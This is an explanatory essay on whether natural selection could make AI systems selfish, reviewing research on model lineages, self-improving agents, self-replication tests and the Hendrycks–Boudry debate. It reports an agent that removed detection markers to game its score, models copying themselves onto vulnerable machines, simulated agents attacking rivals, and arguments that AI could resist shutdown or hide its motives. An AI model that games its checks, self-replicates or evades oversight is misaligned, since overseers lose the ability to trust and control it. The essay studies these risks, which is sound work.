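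The myxoma virus, which Australians released in 1950 to control rabbits, partly supports the saying. The original virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, less deadly strains had become the most common, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. But these strains still killed most of their hosts, and as rabbits evolved resistance, some later strains became extremely deadly again to rabbits that lacked resistance.

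Restraint also fails if several strains share a host, because a strain that spares the host leaves more for its rivals, which may kill the host anyway. It fails too if the parasite can survive without a living host, for example in soil until another host comes along. Restraint is most reliable when the parasite can spread only from a host to its offspring, because the parasite then has no descendants unless its host does. Cancers usually die with their host, but Rainey gives the example of tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have outlived the animals in which they arose.

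An AI lineage that depended on people for electricity and repairs would likewise gain from sparing them only while it had no faster way to spread. Lo and Zhao find something close to this in their model. Depending on people in general would not be enough to protect them, because if many lineages relied on the same population, each could gain by exploiting it a little more than the others did.

### Resource-seeking without a population

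Instrumental convergence also predicts that AI systems will gather resources, but for a different reason. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early statement of the idea, argues that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, copy itself on to other machines and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win more games. The argument applies even to a robot with no ancestors or rivals, as long as it has a goal and understands enough to see what would serve that goal.

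Instrumental convergence and the evolutionary argument can support each other, since agents that gather resources in order to play chess may also leave more copies of themselves. But the two can also conflict, because if agents with very different goals all gather resources equally well, selection doesn't favour those that want resources or descendants for their own sake. The patient settlers who expand first and pursue happiness later are an example of agents that gather resources for another goal.

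Philosophers disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent then chooses whatever best serves those goals on average.

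Some results support the thesis. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if it offers all the same options and some extra ones. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get there. Staying in existence and acquiring information roughly fit this pattern, because an agent that survives or learns something can usually still act as if it hadn't. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, since they don't help with every possible goal.

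Real choices usually open some options and close others, and then there may be no fact about which choice gives more power. Suppose an agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and can press one of two buttons. The first removes any one outcome the agent chooses and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second triples the odds of any one outcome it chooses, which raises that outcome's probability to 25% and lowers each of the others to about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will press the first button, because it can remove the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome will press the second, because this gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that, without further information about goals, no ranking of all situations by power can predict which of two situations an agent is more likely to choose.

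The prediction of instrumental convergence is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little about what agents will do in a world where many of them compete and where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options, but selection has the most scope to act in such a world.

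## Do AI systems form a Darwinian population?

Premise 4 of the evolutionary argument is that AI systems meet the conditions for selection strongly enough for selection to outweigh design. Researchers now have some evidence on variation, heredity and reproduction in AI systems. Its implications depend on what one counts as the replicator, because people copy AI systems in several ways at once.

### What the replicator might be

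| Possible replicator | How copying happens | How faithful the copies are |
|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | Someone duplicates the file | Exact |
| A fine-tuned variant | Someone trains an existing model further, on narrower data | Close, with deliberate changes |
| An agent's code and prompts | A person or an agent copies and edits them | Close, with deliberate changes |
| A design idea | Engineers read about it and rebuild it | Loose |
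| A persona | One model learns from text that another wrote in that persona | Uncertain |

The same AI systems can form a Darwinian population or not, depending on what counts as the replicator. Suppose a company runs one model on 10,000 machines, and customers have written 500 different sets of instructions for it. If the replicator is the file of weights, all 10,000 copies are identical, so selection among them is impossible. If it is the set of instructions, there are 500 variants, and customers select among them by copying the ones that work best, so the instructions form a Darwinian population. If it is a design idea such as the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, it varies too little to form one, because rival companies use it too.

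Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add memories, tools and adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights) to the list of things an AI system could pass on. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage". Regulators would check whether it can create new instances, whether its prompts or memories persist in them, whether anything alters these, and whether rewards or markets favour some versions. These checks roughly match Lewontin's conditions. Rana and Singh add a fifth check, the system's access to web browsers, cloud computers and similar resources, which affects how far a lineage could spread.

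### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest study of heredity among AI models is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers who fine-tune a model there can record which model they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these records to draw family trees. One tree starts with an IBM model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. The IBM model had 18 direct children, but only two of them had children of their own. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

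Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata in place of DNA. This metadata is a short text that lists things like the model's licence, its languages and the task it performs. They measured how similar two models' metadata were by comparing the terms, giving rarer terms more weight. Fine-tuned models from the same family had much more similar metadata than models picked at random. This is enough for heredity in Godfrey-Smith's sense, at least for the features that metadata record.

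But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose 20% of children change some feature, each to something different. A child then matches its parent 80% of the time and its sibling 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If all the changes are the same, siblings also match when both have changed, which raises the figure to 68% (0.64 + 0.2 × 0.2). Siblings match more often than parent and child only if more than half of the children change the feature, and mostly in the same way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation among these models is fast and directed.

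Some of the directed change probably comes from how models are documented. For example, a fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag naming its parent, and siblings share this tag while the parent lacks it. Laufer and colleagues found the same broad pattern in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, but the cards of about 30% of derived models contain phrases like "automatically generated". Software that writes the same standard text for every child would make siblings look alike even if they behaved differently.

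Laufer and colleagues suggest that other changes reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. A child model had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases, usually a more permissive one, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Models also tended to lose languages other than English.

Such pressures need not involve selection. In the Price equation, a difference between parents and children belongs to the transmission term. Measuring the selection term would require comparing how many descendants different models have, such as those with permissive and restrictive licences. The family trees are good evidence of variation and heredity, but they do not show how much selection contributes to the trends.

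Metadata are also a poor guide to behaviour. Two models can share a licence, language and task even if one is far more likely to deceive its users. Laufer and colleagues did not compare the models' weights, and they could trace only the relationships that developers had recorded. They also left out merges, in which a developer combines the weights of two or more models. Merges are still rare, but like sexual reproduction, they could bring together traits that arose in separate lineages.

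### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also inherit traits by training on another model's output. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

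If this were a reliable form of heredity, a developer trying to control what models inherit could read every line of the training data, find only numbers and still pass on an unwanted trait.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they trained a small adapter with LoRA, a common method, but not when they trained all of the student's weights. It was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes, and the size at which it peaked varied by animal. It also depended on the introductory instructions. One student, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the same instructions came first, but in fewer than 1% when the instructions called it Qwen.

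A trait that vanishes when someone rewrites the first line of a prompt is unlikely to be selected for in the long run. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Selection among AI systems does not depend on whether the explanation applies, since anyone who copies a file of weights passes on every trait in it.

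### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some researchers set up evolution among AI agents on purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single agent that writes software. It consisted of a language model and some code that gave the model tools and told it how to work. Each new agent arose in the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher test scores are more likely to become parents, but less so if they already have many children.
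2. The parent analyses records of its own test performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems and receives a score.
4. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The agents vary because they edit their code, and children inherit whatever the parent did not change. They also differ in how many children they have, though Zhang and colleagues deliberately limited how far a successful agent could dominate. Suppose an agent's chance of becoming a parent were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of problems and has four children would be half as likely to be picked as an agent that solves 20% and has none (50/5 against 20/1). Limiting dominance in this way gives mediocre agents a chance to produce better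 descendants. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model never changed, so the improvement all came from the code around it. When Zhang and colleagues connected the best SWE-bench agent's code to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of problems, compared with 19.0% for the original code with that model. Heritable advantages in an agent's code can therefore persist when the code runs with a different model.

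Another run produced a clear case of Goodhart's law. The language model sometimes wrote as if it had used a software tool when it had not, and Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. To detect false claims, they had the code add markers to the record whenever a tool ran, then checked whether the model had imitated those markers in its own text. One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after two modifications in its lineage by removing the markers, which stopped the check from working but did not solve the problem. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

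These experiments meet Lewontin's conditions about as clearly as software can, but they offer little support for premise 3. Agents left more descendants by scoring well, under rules for choosing parents that people had fixed. They had fixed time limits and could not take more computation for themselves. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour.

Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its whole branch of descendants performs. This measure resembles the lineage fitness in Lehmann and colleagues' model. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other recent systems let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

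### Copying without people

In all the cases so far, people arranged the copying. An AI system that could reproduce without help might keep spreading after people wanted it to stop, so several groups test whether models can copy themselves. *SOCK* (2025) introduces one such test and traces the early reports to Pan and colleagues, who in 2024 and 2025 described models that copied themselves, and copies that then made more copies.

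AI systems have since succeeded much more often in self-replication tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that success rates on the institute's tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the safety organisation Palisade Research, reports a rise from 6% to 81% within a year across versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

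In October 2026 Anthropic published its own results. Reuters reported in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. KSL, an American news site, reported that Anthropic still thought small models might be only months away from copying themselves on household devices such as smart ovens.

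These results show what models can do under test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately, and warns that a model with all of them might still be unable to combine them. It found improvement only in controlled, simplified tests, and at the time it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents threatened with shutdown had to move to a new location. Many models that could copy themselves failed to respond correctly under this pressure.

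Palisade's researchers instructed the models to copy themselves and had planted weaknesses in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks the results would look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also says that sending 100 gigabytes to each new computer would be easy to notice. That is more than 250 million times the size of the SQL Slammer worm. Smaller models would be easier to hide, so Anthropic's warning about them is important.

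A copy's fitness depends on how many attempts it makes before someone removes it as well as how often those attempts succeed, so a high success rate in a test doesn't imply high fitness in the world. Suppose each copy makes 20 attempts and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each copy leaves 0.2 new copies on average, and the lineage soon dies out. If defenders took ten times as long to remove each copy, it would leave two on average, and the lineage would double every generation. A small improvement in defences can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in models, if it keeps the average number of new copies per copy below one.

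### Agents that forage and reproduce

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated world where reproduction was easy. Agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The instructions included these rules but no goal of surviving or reproducing.

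In one experiment, with plenty of food and no attacking or sharing, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their number grew exponentially. In another, two agents faced each other in a world without food, each with 20 units of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%. Four of the eight models never attacked and shared energy only occasionally or not at all.

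Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as evidence of survival instincts, but one result makes this doubtful. When they added a sentence calling the agent a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They take this to mean that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was writing text to fit the scene, which the added sentence changed from a struggle for survival to a game. The statistical evidence for the drop is also weak. The published averages fit six trials per condition, so attacks probably fell from five to one, and a standard test gives about an 8% probability of a difference at least that large by chance.

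Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. This weakens the claim that models have instincts of their own, but matters less to the evolutionary argument. If an agent reproduces because it imitates people who value reproduction, and its copies do the same, selection can spread the behaviour wherever it came from. Human writing may also supply survival-seeking variants that would otherwise have to evolve.

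However, the simulation doesn't show selection. The agents in a run used the same model and the same instructions, so offspring inherited no obvious differences that could make some lineages grow faster than others. The simulation also made reproduction available as a simple command. An agent that selects "reproduce" from a list may be unable to copy itself onto a real computer, and may not try.

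### When chance outweighs selection

Even if a population meets all of Lewontin's conditions, chance can determine which variants spread. Biologists call this drift. A useful mutation may disappear because its only carrier happens to die young, and in a small population a slightly harmful one can spread by luck.

The usual rule is that selection prevails over drift only if the effective population size multiplied by a variant's fitness advantage is well above 1. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as it is in the real one. If the product is far below 1, the variant fares almost as if it had no advantage.

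A standard model, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, illustrates the rule. One individual at a time dies at random, and a copy of another takes its place, with fitter individuals more likely to be copied. If a single mutant has r times the fitness of the rest of a population of N, the probability that its descendants eventually take over is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

| Population | No advantage | 1% advantage | 50% advantage |
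|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 33.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.99% | 33.3% |

In a population of 10,000, a 1% advantage makes a mutant about 99 times as likely to take over as it would be by luck alone. In a population of ten, the same advantage makes hardly any difference, because the population size times the advantage is only 0.1. A 50% advantage still matters in a population of ten, because the product is 5.

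If ten companies each run a million copies of their own model, ten million copies are running, but when a company withdraws its model, a million disappear together. The effective population size for selection among the models is therefore about ten. Lo and Zhao also emphasise that copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, and can all fail together. They mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem. If those agents all used the same model, they would count as one individual in selection among models.

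With so few lineages, small differences in how well models get themselves copied will have little effect on which ones survive. A company's bankruptcy, a lawsuit or one manager's decision could easily matter more. But differences in the market can be large. A model that attracts 50% more users than its rivals in every generation would overcome drift fairly often, even in a population of ten. If it started with 1% of the market and its rivals all did equally well, it would still need between 11 and 12 generations to reach half (ln 99 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3). If companies replaced their models once a year, that would take more than a decade, during which they could redesign them many times.

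Even when selection is weak, a harmful trait can spread by chance, through drift. A trait that starts in one of ten lineages and doesn't affect copying has a 10% chance of ending up in all ten. If one company's training accidentally produced a model that sought resources, that trait could become common without any reproductive advantage.

Other replicators are much more numerous. Laufer and colleagues observed about 320,000 cases of a model inheriting from a parent, so small advantages could matter for features that fine-tuning changes, such as a model's style. Features that fine-tuning doesn't change still depend on the success of a few popular base models. Prompts and agent code can be even more numerous, and people can produce and test new versions within hours.

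Even copies with identical weights could become different individuals if each kept its own memories. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. If a company ran a million such agents and regularly replaced the memories of the least successful with those of the most successful, selection would act on a million variants of a single model. An advantage of one part in a thousand would then be enough to overcome drift, though it would be far too small to matter among ten companies' models.

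## Who controls reproduction: the dispute over breeding and uncontrolled evolution

Selection shaped both wolves and sheepdogs, but people decided which sheepdogs would breed. Much of the dispute over the evolutionary argument is about this difference. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they may be able to favour obedient ones, as they did with sheepdogs. Even the argument's main critics expect trouble if AI systems start to reproduce without anyone's permission.

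### The claim that AI has no drive to dominate

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun set out the optimistic view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They think people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, where clever individuals could rise in the group and leave more offspring. In their view, intelligence helps an animal reach its goals, as horns do, but doesn't supply those goals. They expect AI systems to lack a survival instinct and to serve whatever goals people set, because these systems never went through natural selection.

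They support this with examples of intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. So intelligence doesn't always bring a drive to dominate, but the male elephants suggest that competition over reproduction can produce one. Zador and LeCun's reassurance therefore holds only as long as AI systems don't face such competition.

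### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

In his account, competition among companies and among states ensures that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. The systems will vary because individuals, companies and armies want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors because developers modify existing systems, train new ones to imitate old ones, and reuse designs and data even when they start from scratch. Some will spread faster than others because customers adopt the ones that work best and rival developers copy them.

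Hendrycks also expects competition to push people out of the process. In his scenario, a company checks an AI system's work carefully at first. After months without a serious error, it stops checking to save money. Later it gives the system vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do the same lose ground. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people have little influence over what those successors are like.

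Hendrycks gives several reasons why selfish systems would do well. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system can do everything the first can, and sometimes has profitable illegal options too, so it will tend to outperform the first. Managers are also more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one their company's daily operations depend on, even if neither system has the goal of surviving. He adds that a system with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

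As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares the chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with later AI. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have acquired abilities that their developers did not predict. The comparison shows that developers will give up some understanding of their systems for better performance in order to compete, but not that the resulting systems seek power, since a system that nobody understands may still be docile.

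Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense, which ignores intentions, so an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, also counts AI that helps people build more intelligent systems, if those systems happen to be harder to interpret. By this standard, a steam drill that replaced railway workers was selfish. Competition plausibly favours machines that are selfish in this sense, but a steam drill does nothing to stop people from switching it off. Hendrycks needs further evidence to show that competition also favours machines that resist people.

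He also predicts "fitness convergence", meaning that if AI systems can edit their own values, those that value anything besides their own spread will lose to those that value nothing else. But the settlers in the earlier discussion of space, who expand first and pursue happiness later, lose almost nothing by having another goal. Fitness convergence requires other values to be a handicap, and they may not be for a system that can postpone pursuing them.

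### Why Hendrycks expects little kindness

Selection has also made many animals cooperative. Hendrycks considers the mechanisms usually used to explain this and concludes that they would favour cooperation among AI systems much more than cooperation between AI systems and people.

Reciprocity works only while each partner has something to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks highly capable AI systems would have as little to gain from cooperating with people. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help other AI systems, which are more like them than people are. (Hendrycks says that Hamilton's rule requires the cost-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness, when it must be lower, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this.) Selection among groups would favour mixed groups of people and AI only if the people contributed something. It can also make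 groups more hostile to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which are often generous within their troop but vicious towards other troops.

Hendrycks argues that we can safely expect more intelligent AI systems to be more moral only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems choose to act on them. He doubts each of these conditions. A system that sought the greatest total happiness, for example, might conclude that digital minds use resources more efficiently than people do.

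The arguments about reciprocity and groups apply only once AI no longer needs people, and Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could work with systems about as capable as a human. He also asks what an AI would gain from cooperating, as if it already reproduced independently of people. But people can breed for cooperation, and a sheepdog helps a shepherd mainly because people bred from dogs that helped.

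Hendrycks proposes using several remedies together to make up for the flaws in each. Developers could give AI systems better objectives, for example by having a system simulate a "moral parliament". If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being correct, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics 30% each, the parliament would have delegates in those proportions, who would bargain over what the system should do.

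He doesn't think good objectives can remove all deception. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people often behave well when they might get caught. He therefore also wants developers to examine what systems believe and plan, and to build in something like a conscience. Honesty alone would not be enough, since a system might sincerely believe its harmful plan was safe. His last remedies are institutions, including regulators and coalitions of AI systems that restrain other AI systems.

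### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that little can be inferred from this about what will evolve. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations in a "Darwinian space". The dimensions of this space are features that make a population a clearer or more marginal case of natural selection.

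One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their features. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is. On a smooth landscape, small changes usually have small effects, so a lineage can improve step by step. A third is reproductive specialisation, as in animals, where only eggs and sperm produce the next generation. A fourth is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. Empires that grow at their neighbours' expense are a marginal case because they don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce without varying.

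Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which AI development differs from typical biological evolution:

| Dimension | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Largely engineers with some understanding of the effects |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
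| Selection | By the environment, without foresight | By developers, customers and regulators |

They argue that selection weakens when improvements pass freely between lineages, as when one company borrows another's idea. But evolution can still do harm under these conditions. Bacteria also exchange genes between unrelated lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that this helps them acquire resistance to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation. An AI system might likewise find code that helps it replicate and add that code to itself.

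Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be whether intelligent agents direct the process, and above all whether they do the selecting. Even if all the variation is random, a breeder can decide what spreads. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection by showing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets, and then predicting the selfishness typical of evolution without a breeder.

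### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control become feral.

People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attacked people were often killed or kept from breeding. The dogs varied, inherited their temperament and reproduced at different rates, so selection took place, but it favoured meekness. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles dog breeding, because developers decide which models to modify, release and withdraw, and will probably try to remove signs of deceit or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that systems slightly better at serving people will multiply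 over the generations, while those that don't do what people want will soon die out.

Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill.

One objection is that a clever system might work out what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system wouldn't hide selfish motives unless it already had them, so the objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

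This is a good answer to the claim that selection *creates* selfishness under human supervision. It doesn't show that supervision would remove selfishness that arose in some other way, because selection doesn't remove a hidden motive if systems with it pass the same tests as systems without it.

### Safety in a competitive market

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can lead to results that none of them wanted, but they give examples of competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and serious failures can ruin them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, despite early predictions that competition would lower its safety standards.

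Boudry and Friederich recognise two important differences between AI and technologies such as reactors and aircraft. Engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich argue that these differences make AI harder to regulate but don't favour selfishness, since breeders produced docile animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

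The airline example has another weakness. Passengers risk their own lives when they fly, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. But a company that uses an aggressive AI system to outbid rivals or evade regulators may profit from behaviour that harms other people. Customers will punish harms that they notice and suffer themselves. Deterring other harms requires laws or liability, which Boudry and Friederich also include among the pressures that made older technologies safer.

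Boudry and Friederich end by agreeing with part of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect agents that seek dominance and resist shutdown if AI systems competed for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations without human control. They think such a contest could arise by accident or be set up on purpose.

Even then, they suggest, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This is plausible for one system with no rivals. But if many systems design successors and compete, the designs that spread fastest will still become common, whatever each designer intended. Companies also plan ahead, yet competition among them has results that nobody planned.

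### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open environments do the selecting. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute behind the paper, they want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

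Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the distinction is almost the same as the one between domesticated and feral systems. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he also agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. Evolving systems could be dangerous with far less intelligence, as viruses are.

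Researchers disagree about how safe breeding is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers select animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk or the size of a corn stalk, which don't affect how easy the organisms are to control. Developers, they argue, select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that let people control other species.

Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while the objection concerns systems that can write software, use the internet and understand their own situation. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect companies to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful.

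Another objection is that no central authority controls AI reproduction. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and rival companies all influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that the old crop varieties and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders. He argues that having many different breeders makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish, just as dogs evolved in many different directions.

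Boudry is right that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. But more breeders make an escape more likely, because one careless breeder is enough to cause it. If each of 1,000 independent developers had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a system that reproduces without supervision, the chance of at least one release in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry regards these platforms and adversaries as human breeders with bad aims, like tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive. He argues that calling the resulting systems "selfish" hides the people responsible, and compares it to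 saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

This dispute is partly about words. A model that someone bred to evade filters would be dangerous whether the process is called breeding or uncontrolled evolution. Who is to blame matters legally, but the model's ability to avoid detection would also help it reproduce if it escaped.

PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a shorter version of Boudry's answer, with a response from the original authors. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that evaluators of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, or "phenotype", and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the results rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If people use that system a million times a day, it could still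 fail up to about 300 times a day. If the failures occur only in situations that the tests left out, the results are even weaker evidence of how common they are.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that evaluators will probably have to rely on behaviour, but repeats that animal breeders did the same for thousands of years. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary failures, since a farmer can kill a vicious bull and the damage stays on the farm. But people can copy a flawed AI system thousands of times before anyone discovers the flaw.

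### When breeders get what they didn't choose

Breeders who select for one feature often get another along with it. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich mention that new varieties of potato have sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The domestication analogy therefore allows for harmful side effects, which are more likely when the feature breeders want tends to occur together with a harmful one.

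Suppose usefulness and resistance to shutdown are both normally distributed among AI systems, and copies inherit both traits. Suppose developers copy only the most useful 1%, which average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in usefulness. If the two traits have a correlation of 0.3, one round of selection raises average resistance to shutdown by 0.3 × 2.67 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, average resistance stays the same, and if it is −0.3, average resistance falls by 0.8 standard deviations.

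Boudry and Friederich's conclusion relies on the second or third case. They say that selfish systems are unlikely to have an advantage as long as people's criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. Hendrycks's claim that influence and resources make a system more useful to its owner implies the first case. Neither side has measured the correlation, which probably varies by task. Acquiring resources may make a system that manages investments more useful, but it does not make a translation program more useful. Developers can also lower the correlation by rejecting systems that resist shutdown, to the extent that tests detect this resistance.

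Competition affects how strict developers are. A cautious company might reject a very useful system because it resists shutdown, then lose customers to a company that accepts the risk. Selection would then act on developers as well as their systems. Boudry cites evidence that competition has so far had the opposite effect, because companies want reliable products and newer models score better on alignment tests. These scores are encouraging, but the tests share the weaknesses of other proxies, and the trend could change if some dangerous behaviour became very profitable.

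People have also controlled the reproduction of some species much better than others. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and they suggest that intelligence is steadily reducing the role of blind selection. But cattle are large, slow to reproduce and easy to fence in. Microbes are tiny and multiply quickly, and by Boudry's count people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Software is more like microbes than cattle because people can copy it quickly and it can easily go undetected, though the largest models still need specialised computers that are easier to find.

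### What happens after an escape

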